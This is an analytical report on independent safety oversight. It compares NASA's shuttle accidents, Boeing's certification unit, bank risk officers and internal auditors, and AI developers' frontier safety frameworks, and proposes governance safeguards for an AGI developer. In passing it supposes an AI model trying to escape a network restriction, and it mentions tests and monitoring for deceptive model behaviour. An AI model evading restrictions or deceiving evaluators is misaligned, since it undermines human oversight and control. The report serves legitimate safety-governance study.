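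The engineers' evidence was thin, because soot had also got past the seals on a flight at 75 degrees and Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. When the evidence is that thin, the decision depends on which side has to prove its case. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready, but Lund testified that on this night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he realised only days later that the roles had switched. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved the seals would fail, because even on Challenger five of them held.

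The shuttle's 24 safe flights were also weak evidence of low risk. Even if every flight had carried a one-in-25 chance of disaster, the shuttle would have had about a 38% chance of completing 24 in a row.

Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to his thinking, but the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". A company's veto is hard to use against a customer it depends on for revenue.

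### Columbia

The Rogers Commission wanted a central safety office, independent of the programmes, with direct authority over safety work throughout NASA. NASA responded by creating an office whose head reported to the Administrator. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that this fell short, because the new head could not direct the safety staff at NASA's centres, who still depended on the programmes for money. The GAO had made the same criticism in 1990, and NASA had not changed the funding arrangement.

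In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing, and one asked a manager at Kennedy about using the Defense Department's classified cameras, which were far better than NASA's own (NASA case study, 2013). Managers saw no need for pictures and turned the engineers down. On 1 February Columbia broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. The board that investigated the accident counted three separate requests for pictures and at least eight other missed chances to discover the damage (reproduced by Spaceflight Now).

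Without pictures, the engineers estimated the damage with a computer model normally used for objects about 400 times smaller than the foam. They then had to persuade the managers that the shuttle was in danger, without the evidence that could have shown it. The board wrote that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof". Managers also told the board that nothing could have been done for a damaged shuttle, but they had never studied the question, so their belief was a poor reason not to get pictures.

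This time safety staff attended the meetings but were mostly silent. The shuttle programme "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so its budget determined how much checking it received, and the people doing the checking depended on the programme for their jobs. One official at Johnson represented the centre, the programme and headquarters on safety, and so had to independently assess work that was partly the official's own. Safety staff who wanted to object had to win an argument in committee against people who, the board wrote, almost always had "more information and analytic capability".

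Exceptions had also become routine. NASA listed 4,222 component failures or hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about three-quarters. More than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years.

### An authority that owns the rules

The board found a better arrangement in the US Navy, whose reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. Navy programme managers manage cost and schedule, while a separate technical authority sets the safety requirements and decides on exceptions. The director of the reactor programme serves for at least eight years. The board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks whether Air Force rockets are ready to launch. The rockets it helped to verify failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial ones. That comparison is weak evidence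 that the checks prevented failures, because the rockets and their funding also differed.

A task force had proposed in 2002 that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" needed for every launch. The board considered this imperfect but agreed that some independent body should be able to stop a launch. In its main recommendation, it went further and called for a Technical Engineering Authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's requirements. The authority would write the technical standards, have the sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently check launch readiness. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, said in 2003 that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins," as Warwick reported in the aviation magazine Flight International.

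Under this arrangement Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint. The authority would also have decided whether O-ring damage was an anomaly. The booster project had decided that it wasn't, and so kept it out of the shuttle's tracking system. In an AI developer, if a model tried twice in forty trials to get round a network restriction, a similar authority would decide whether this was an incident or a noisy test. The executive who had promised a launch date could not make that judgement or exempt the model from the restriction.

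### What NASA did with the recommendation

NASA first gave the new authority to a scattered group of engineers with special powers. After the first shuttle flight following the accident, the chief engineer and a new Administrator moved it into the existing engineering departments. In a statement on SpaceRef, members of the group that reviewed NASA's return to flight praised the workforce but criticised "leadership and managerial shortfalls".

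NASA's technical authority system has three branches, for engineering, safety and health, according to the agency's *Technical Authority FAQs*. Their staff approve waivers and can escalate disagreements through a reporting line separate from the programme's. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* describes organisational and financial separation from the programmes, and the agency's 2021 budget request, *Safety, Security, and Mission Services*, gives technical authority its own programme.

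The separation is less complete than the board wanted. According to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*, the authority passes down through the directors of NASA's centres, and the programme manager remains responsible for safety. A centre director probably has reason to avoid conflict with a large programme, because it brings work to the centre.

NASA began an internal review in February 2017 to find out whether it was meeting the board's intent, according to the minutes of one of its councils (NASA (2018)). In 2018, fifteen years after the Columbia accident, the council approved a plan to define the minimum core of technical authority that needed independent funding and to look for gaps in it, according to a NASA decision memo.

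NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times before retiring it in 2011 and did not lose another. That record is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that safety had improved. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and even at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights without a loss.

### Boeing's engineers and the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, does not have enough staff to review every new Boeing design in full, so it lets certain Boeing employees act on its behalf (Stars and Stripes, 2021). These employees belong to a special unit in the company that checks whether the work meets the FAA's rules. They can make decisions that go against Boeing's interests, but Boeing pays them. The advantage is that the people who know the aircraft best do the checking.

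Boeing surveyed this unit in November 2016, while it was developing the 737 MAX. According to DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who led the House investigation of the aircraft, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Business Insider reports that respondents named workload and schedule as major causes of the pressure, and that the survey included a warning about conflict when employees both develop and certify the same work. An individual gave Congress the results. They were not among the documents Boeing had formally handed over, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* (2019).

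The MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had told the FAA at least twice that pilots' manuals and training did not need to cover MCAS, arguing that it worked only far outside normal flight. DeFazio and Larsen point out that it activated within normal flight both times. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* discusses the 2016 survey in its chapter on production pressure. The survey gave Boeing evidence of a problem with the unit's independence two years before the first crash, but it was not specific to the MAX, so it can't show that pressure on the unit caused these mistakes.

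Pressure on the unit's engineers continued after the crashes. In a 2019 Boeing survey, 44% of them reported undue pressure. When Boeing asked again, 49% said that interference had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it was worse, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*. In a 2021 FAA survey, 35% of the Boeing employees interviewed raised concerns about conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. The FAA told Boeing in a letter that the company's culture "appears to hamper" open communication between the unit and the agency (Aviacionaldia, 2021).

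In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over these employees and ordered an outside review. The expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews, and the FAA published the panel's report in February 2024. Koenig (2024) reports that the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers over safety, and that staff who check the planes doubted they could raise problems without retaliation.

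Boeing had by then reorganised the unit to make interference harder. The panel agreed that this had helped, but found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that help decide who is furloughed, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*. Some staff told the panel that they had missed an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. The panel also found that both Boeing and the FAA had overruled the unit's findings, which leaves its reviewers with no obvious place to appeal.

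The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone (FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024)). In July 2026, after an eight-month safety review, it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, according to Walsh's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (2026). These certificates confirm that each finished aircraft is fit to fly. The problems with MCAS arose in the separate process of approving a new design, so the FAA's decision is limited evidence that the design reviewers are now independent.

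In November the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). Airways Magazine's *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification* reports that Boeing has appointed an executive to review its certification work while two new models await approval.

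### How capture happens

Managers at NASA and Boeing could put pressure on safety engineers without ordering them to approve something dangerous. A programme that buys its safety services can buy less from a centre that raises objections. A manager can deny one engineer an annual raise, and colleagues who hear about it will infer that objecting can hurt their pay. Separate funding removes much of this pressure, as long as the funder also sets individual salaries and decides whom to lay off.

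Career incentives weaken safety units more slowly. The Columbia board noted that safety work at NASA had lost prestige, which gives ambitious engineers a reason to avoid it. CNN's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* (2024) reports that managers at Boeing sometimes reassigned members of the unit, and that the unit was losing experienced people. Neither investigation measured whether the staff who objected most often were the most likely to leave. If they were, the unit would gradually fill with people who seldom object, even if nobody who stayed had changed their mind. The problem would be worse at a sole AGI developer, because reviewers who hoped to return to research would need the goodwill of the research managers and could not find similar work at another company.

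Reviewers also rely on the builders for information. The FAA knew about MCAS largely through Boeing, and Columbia's engineers could not get pictures without the programme's help. Paying reviewers independently does not solve this. An AI safety unit with its own budget would still depend on the research staff if they chose which test results to pass on, or if only they could explain a strange result.

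This kind of dependence makes it easy to shift the burden of proof. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan places that burden on the builders, who must make a safety case before each major step. In 1986, NASA similarly required contractors to certify in writing that their hardware was ready. That rule still applied during the call on 27 January, and Thiokol sent its signed recommendation to launch that night. But the managers demanding proof wanted to launch, so in practice the engineers had to show that the booster would fail.

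An AI developer could make that reversal harder by having its reviewers write down, before testing starts, which results would block a model. If they had written that two escape attempts in forty trials would be enough, the head of research could not reasonably ask afterward for proof that two attempts were more than noise. The reviewers would still need to present the results to someone who had not promised a launch date.

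## Risk officers and internal auditors in banks

The investigators at NASA and Boeing worked backwards from a few accidents, so they could only estimate what a more independent safety office would have achieved. Banks allow a better test because hundreds of them do similar work with different internal checks and publish their accounts, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit them all at about the same time. Economists have used this to study whether banks with stronger risk officers lose less money.

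### A trade, a limit and an audit

Traders are the first of a bank's three lines of defense, and the risk department is the second. The risk department limits a trading desk's value at risk, the loss the desk should exceed on only about one day in twenty. Suppose the limit is $5 million, and a trader wants to buy $200 million of corporate bonds that would raise the desk's value at risk to $6 million. The trader can sell something else first or ask the risk officer for a higher limit. The risk officer can refuse, or allow $6 million for two weeks and record the reason.

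Some months later the internal auditors, the third line, pull a sample of these exceptions. They check that someone with the authority approved each one, that it ended after the two weeks allowed, and that the model behind the estimate was sound. They report to the audit committee of the bank's board.

The risk officer has the hardest job of the three, because the trader's bonus probably depends on the trade and the trader's boss may be one of the most powerful people in the bank.

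### Who appoints, pays and dismisses them

In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, adopted "heightened standards" for those with at least $50 billion in assets. Under these standards (OCC 2023), the chief risk executive ranks one level below the chief executive and can go to the board at any time. The board or its risk committee must approve that person's appointment, removal and annual pay, and nobody who runs a trading or lending business may oversee the risk department. The board's audit committee gives the head of internal audit similar protection.

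The standards also require the risk department to tell both the chief executive and the board when it disagrees significantly with a business unit about a risk. It must tell the board when it disagrees with the chief executive about a risk, or when the chief executive lets a business unit ignore the rules. An AGI developer could copy this duty almost word for word, which would give a safety head who bypassed the chief executive a good defence against accusations of disloyalty.

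Under the OCC's standards, a chief executive can still propose a dismissal for the board to approve. Switzerland goes further, according to FINMA (2017), the Swiss financial regulator, because the board itself appoints and removes the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors' global standards, published in January 2024 and in force since January 2025, have the board authorise the chief auditor's appointment and removal. They are weaker on pay, since the board only gives management its views. None of these rules limits the grounds for dismissal, so how well they protect these officers depends on the board.

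### Risk departments in the crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk departments of 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Four of the score's six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee has an independent member with finance experience and whether it meets more often than average. They measured each bank's risk as the average fall in its share price on its worst 5% of trading days, which was 4.7% for the average bank.

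Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had 10.6% smaller losses on the worst days of the crisis, fewer bad loans and higher profits. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, losses on the worst days were 5.4% to 13.2% smaller, depending on the method. That would reduce a typical 4.7% loss to between 4.1% and 4.4%, a useful but modest improvement.

A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and hire a stronger risk officer, and in that case the officer may have changed little. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. The banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk departments afterwards, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes any permanent difference in culture, and stronger risk departments were still linked to lower risk. But a bank might also become more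 cautious after a scare, cutting its risks and promoting its risk officer at once. After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that this could not explain the whole result, though they think caution and risk departments both have real effects that are very hard to separate.

The share of banks in the sample with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, so having the position was not enough to prevent a crisis. Outside the crisis years, banks with stronger risk departments did no better on the stock market, so an executive who weakened the department in a good year would have seen no warning in the share price.

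### Reporting to the board

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared banks by whom their chief risk officer reported to. The full sample was 372 American banks, but reporting details were available for only 85 of the larger ones. Those 85 lost an average of 26% of their share value between July 2007 and December 2008. After allowing for size, capital and other differences, banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board kept about 24 percentage points more of their value, and banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive kept about 28 points less, than banks with neither arrangement.

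These effects are very large, but only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. Two or three unusual banks in either group could produce much of the gap. A board that asks to hear from the risk officer directly is also likely to be worried about risk already, and Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid statistical method for ruling out such hidden differences. The result fits the theory well but is not conclusive.

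The same study found that banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some calculations did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that before the crisis, boards had pushed for risks that shareholders liked. An AGI developer's safety head who reports to the board would have the same problem if the directors were keener to launch than the chief executive.

Directors with careers in finance did not help in that sample either. However, *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau and Thum, 2024) reports that German banks with more competent supervisory boards had smaller losses in the crisis. The studies cover different countries and define expertise differently. Banks with weak boards may also have had worse business models for other reasons, so neither finding shows what would happen if a bank replaced its directors.

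### A second signature on a mortgage

The strongest evidence that an independent check changes outcomes comes from one bank. In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) studied 75,000 of its mortgage applications. Loan officers could approve the safer ones alone but needed the risk department's approval for the rest. The bank separated the two groups with a sharp cut-off based on hard information about the borrower, so applicants just either side of it were almost equally risky, but only those on one side faced a second reviewer. The bank also moved the cut-off during the period, which let Berg compare similar applications under both rules. The risk department's involvement cut the default rate by more than half.

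This design deals with most of the doubts about the studies of whole banks, because the same bank with the same culture handled both groups. It does not show why the second reviewer helped. In the working paper, Berg (2014) describes banks as deliberately giving the two sides opposing incentives, so that loan officers pursue volume and risk managers watch for risk. In slides for a Chicago conference, Berg compared the risk manager to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. The advocate knew no more than anyone else and rarely got a candidate rejected, but people prepared better cases because they expected opposition. In *Session on "Risk Management"*, DeYoung (2014), the economist who discussed the paper at the conference, found the effect large and robust but wanted to know more about what caused it.

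If Berg is right, reviewers at an AGI developer could do some good even if they understood a model less well than its builders did. They would still need the power to refuse, or the builders would have no reason to prepare. But the loan officers in Berg's study were fairly junior, and the bank's leaders wanted the check to work. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about controlling subordinates and very little about controlling a chief executive.

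Risk managers' pay may matter as well. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, studied American subprime mortgages that lenders could sell to investors, which gave lenders less reason to check borrowers carefully. They found that stronger risk departments partly offset this, with strength measured, according to Ellul and Yerramilli, by the risk manager's share of the total pay of the five highest-paid executives. High pay might give risk managers influence, or lenders that already cared about loan quality might pay them more. The study had a plausibly random source of variation in how easily lenders could sell their loans, but not in risk managers' pay.

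### JPMorgan changes the measurement

A risk limit restrains a trader only if the trader does not control how the risk is measured. Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied what happened when regulators let banks use their own risk models to calculate their capital requirements. The banks systematically understated their risks, especially where they had the most to gain. That pattern is hard to explain as honest error, though the banks' intent can't be observed directly.

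An expensive example occurred at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. One London trader's positions were so big that rivals called him the London Whale. In January the office broke its value-at-risk limit, and its trades pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit. Chief executive Jamie Dimon and the chief risk officer temporarily raised the bank-wide limit.

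At the end of the month the office began using a new model, which cut its measured value at risk by half, from $132 million to $66 million, with no change in what it owned. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the portfolio then grew to $157 billion by the end of March, about three times its size at the start of the year. The subcommittee also counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion.

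JPMorgan's review found that the new model ran through a series of spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the markets look calmer than they were. The analyst who built the model worked for the traders' side. The bank had a separate group to vet models, but the traders pressed it to hurry, and the review found some evidence that the group rushed and overlooked flaws. In a 2013 settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the bank admitted that senior managers had then been slow to tell the board's audit committee what they had learned.

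The bank formally had every line of defence, and nobody had to dismiss a risk officer to get past them. The leaders of an AGI developer could do the same by replacing a test that a model keeps failing with one it passes. The new test would sometimes be better, so one safeguard would be to run both for several months and apply the stricter result, with the safety reviewers deciding when to retire the old test.

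### Silicon Valley Bank without a risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, had put much of its customers' money into long-dated bonds when interest rates were low. Those bonds would lose value if rates rose. Its chief risk officer left the role in April 2022, soon after the Federal Reserve began raising rates quickly, and her successor started in late December. In March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of some of its bonds. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the following morning.

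The empty post probably did not cause the failure. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that the bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, when it had a risk officer. But the vacancy removed the person best placed to object to what managers did next. In April 2022, the month the risk officer stepped down, managers responded to a breach by changing the model's assumption about how long customers would leave their money in the bank, which made the risk look smaller. The review found little support for the change. The bank also dropped hedges against rising rates. Executives' bonuses depended on short-term profits and share returns, with no measure of risk.

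The board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before. Aebi and colleagues found that, among banks with a risk committee, those whose committee met more often did better in the crisis, but a committee may also meet often because the bank is in trouble.

Federal Reserve rules required a bank of this size to have a chief risk officer, but they did not restrict what the bank could do while the post was empty. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, empty seats on the board would stop the project. An AGI developer could similarly bar new training runs while its safety post was vacant. The chief executive might then rush to appoint someone agreeable, so the developer's board would have to choose the officer.

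### Why banks are a favourable case

Banks have a supervisor who can inspect their records, order changes, remove executives and close them down, but even this support can weaken. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would reduce the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The banks' trade association supported the change but asked the regulator to consider scrapping the standards, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges OCC to rescind heightened supervisory standards threshold* (2026). The threshold in the OCC text was still $50 billion in late August 2026.

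That month the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The new rule leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing lesser risks (Sanneh 2026, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*). An empty risk post looks like a matter of process until the bank loses money, and a missing safety reviewer at an AGI developer would look the same until something went wrong, though examiners may well have wasted time on paperwork.

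Bank losses are also easy to measure. A borrower either repays or doesn't, usually within a few years, so a bank can learn which of its reviewers were right. An AGI developer might have years of near misses that people interpret differently, followed by one accident too serious to learn from. Economists can also compare banks that gave their risk officers more power with banks that didn't. A sole developer would have no others to compare with, so nobody could tell whether a year without incidents was due to good reviewers or luck.

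A risk officer who falls out with a chief executive can usually find similar work at another bank, and regulators and consultants hire risk staff too. A sole developer could give its senior reviewers some of the same job security by guaranteeing them several years' pay if it dismissed them, with an outside trustee holding the money.

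## Risk and audit functions in AI companies' own rules

Supervisors tell large banks how independent their risk officers must be, whereas AI companies mostly decide this for themselves. The companies publish documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who approves the next step. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they break it. It is still unclear what legally counts as a violation, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The fines also give companies a reason to promise little, since a company that makes fewer commitments has fewer it can be fined for breaking.

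### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, puts one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying it out. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the policy has enough resources, and interprets it where it is unclear. The officer also receives reports of violations.

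Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They send the report, with the internal criticism, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving it. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its management.

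The procedure does not cover what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, so the officer's approval may not amount to a veto. The policy's governance section also does not limit who may appoint, pay or dismiss the officer. The officer and the chief executive might have an understanding about this, but outsiders cannot know.

The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. A sole developer could not make that argument, so under these rules the chief executive and the officer would decide without needing approval from the board or the trust. They would apply a stricter test, though. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor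 is close, it promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development until it has one.

Anthropic also recommends that companies with models this capable restrict the ability of staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to bypass internal rules on using them. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or models.

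The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. The company can still choose to pause. In late November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause in general release need not stop training or internal use, and the company's leaders can presumably end it when they choose.

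### Reporting violations and calling in outsiders

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to send it to a board member. The company must investigate, protect the person from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all such reports, including those it could not substantiate. It must tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

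In October 2024, Anthropic reported that in the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other rounds. It responded to the delay by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that less frequent tests were better than rushed ones. That may well be true, but the change also shows how easily a company that writes its own rules can change one it has just broken.

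About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. A fuller outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the AI research threshold) and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Since April, the trust has also been able to require an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and they may publish anything except confidential information.

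The outside reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By the time they get it, the chief executive and the officer have already approved it, so the reviewers have no part in that decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

It has also become hard to tell when outside review is compulsory. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the AI research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the safety document for its newest model, Anthropic had written that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But review is compulsory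 only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic could have met the threshold as a company without having to get an outside review. The trust could settle the matter by asking for one.

Other outside checks are voluntary. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government safety institute, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. By November Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators embedded in the company, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

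### Google DeepMind's councils

According to Google (2026), a committee called the Launch Review forum approves model releases at Google DeepMind. An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, complements these reviews. The council gives some directors a direct view of AGI, but they sit on it alongside the managers who run the business.

Google DeepMind's written framework has been less specific. The February 2025 version named three bodies that could review decisions, including an AGI Safety Council. The September version replaced the names with "appropriate governance function" and allowed the company to justify a release by comparing its risks with those of competitors' models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, has a new governance section. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework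 v3.1*, welcomed the update overall but called this section thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

### Twelve companies compared

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A score of 0% means the framework omits the subject, 50% means it covers the subject with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. One researcher scored the governance criteria, a second scored the rest, and two others checked the results.

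Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. These are the results for governance and for three of the roles within it:

| Company | Governance overall | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% | 25% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
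| NVIDIA | 23% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Amazon | 21% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Naver | 18% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Cohere | 7% | 25% | 0% | 10% or less |

No company scored well on all three roles. Anthropic had an officer but no board risk committee, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. OpenAI's framework allowed a committee of directors to review management's decisions and the board to reverse them. Naver, a South Korean internet company, left final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee. Neither OpenAI's nor Naver's framework mentioned internal audit. Microsoft got the highest audit score because its framework falls under the company's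 ordinary internal audit, though it is unclear whether those auditors examine AI risks or only check compliance.

A framework that combined the best governance practice from each company would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices, without waiting for new safety research.

The scores measure written promises, not practice. A company can break a good promise, as xAI did when it released its Grok 4 model without the safety documentation it had committed to publishing. It can also do more than it writes down. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA almost certainly have auditors. Their zeros mean that their frameworks give those auditors no role in AI safety. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance. SaferAI disclosed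 this and published its reasoning for every score so that others can check it.

Some scores are out of date because they cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which predates the rules on Risk Reports. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside reviewers' findings, but Anthropic's current policy would probably earn some credit there.

### The case for an internal auditor

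According to Gomez and colleagues, Jonas Schuett was among the first to argue, in 2024, that AI developers need internal audit. Companies already pay outsiders to test whether a model can do something dangerous, but those tests reveal little about whether staff follow the company's safety rules or whether the rules work. Internal auditors who report to the board could check both.

Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the Code's eighth commitment, a signatory must decide and record who is responsible for assessing whether its processes for finding, reducing and monitoring systemic risks are adequate. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories can choose how to organise this work, so they could use their own auditors, an outside firm or both.

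Gomez and colleagues describe four choices a company would then have to make. The first is what to audit. Auditing a model directly, for example by checking whether its safety tests were valid, gives the best evidence about dangerous abilities, but it is expensive and the results soon go out of date. Auditing the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, draws on established computer security methods and stays useful for longer. Auditing governance, meaning who decides and who can overrule them, is cheapest but can miss what happens in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, for example, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident policies, but it had not fixed a known flaw that the attackers used.

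The second choice is who does the audits. The company's own staff know its systems and can see secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt that the company can judge itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, though it may also want to sell the company consulting services. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor on staff who brings in specialists as needed. The mix can change over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its whole audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

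Audit frequency matters because AI companies move quickly. High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year, but major AI models come out about every 110 days, so roughly three would appear between annual audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to about half the time between releases. Software could check access logs continuously, but it would need auditing too.

The fourth choice is how much auditors may see. Gomez and colleagues suggest having auditors work in sealed computer environments from which they cannot copy anything, and limiting their access by time and volume. OpenAI used limits of this kind when it let Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, read its models' private reasoning. If a company refuses access to technical evidence, its auditors should tell the board that they can give only limited assurance.

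### An audit of who could override a release

Suppose a developer's policy lets it release a model only if the chief executive and the head of safety review both agree. The board asks its auditors whether anyone could bypass this rule. Several of the checks below come from Gomez and colleagues, but the results are invented.

The auditors start with the written rules and find an emergency clause that lets the head of deployment release an urgent fix and seek approval within a day. They then check the release system. The policy implies that only a few people can put a model into service, but eleven accounts have permission to do so, including nine that belong to engineers who needed it for an old project.

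Next they list every model version that went into use during the year, working from the computer logs instead of the safety team's records. They find fourteen versions but only twelve approvals. One of the two unapproved versions was properly covered by the emergency clause. The other was a model that the head of research had given to 200 staff and described as an experiment.

For each of the twelve approved versions, the auditors compare the digital fingerprint of the model the safety team tested with that of the model in use. Eleven match. Researchers had kept training the twelfth for three days after the tests, so nobody had tested the version people were using.

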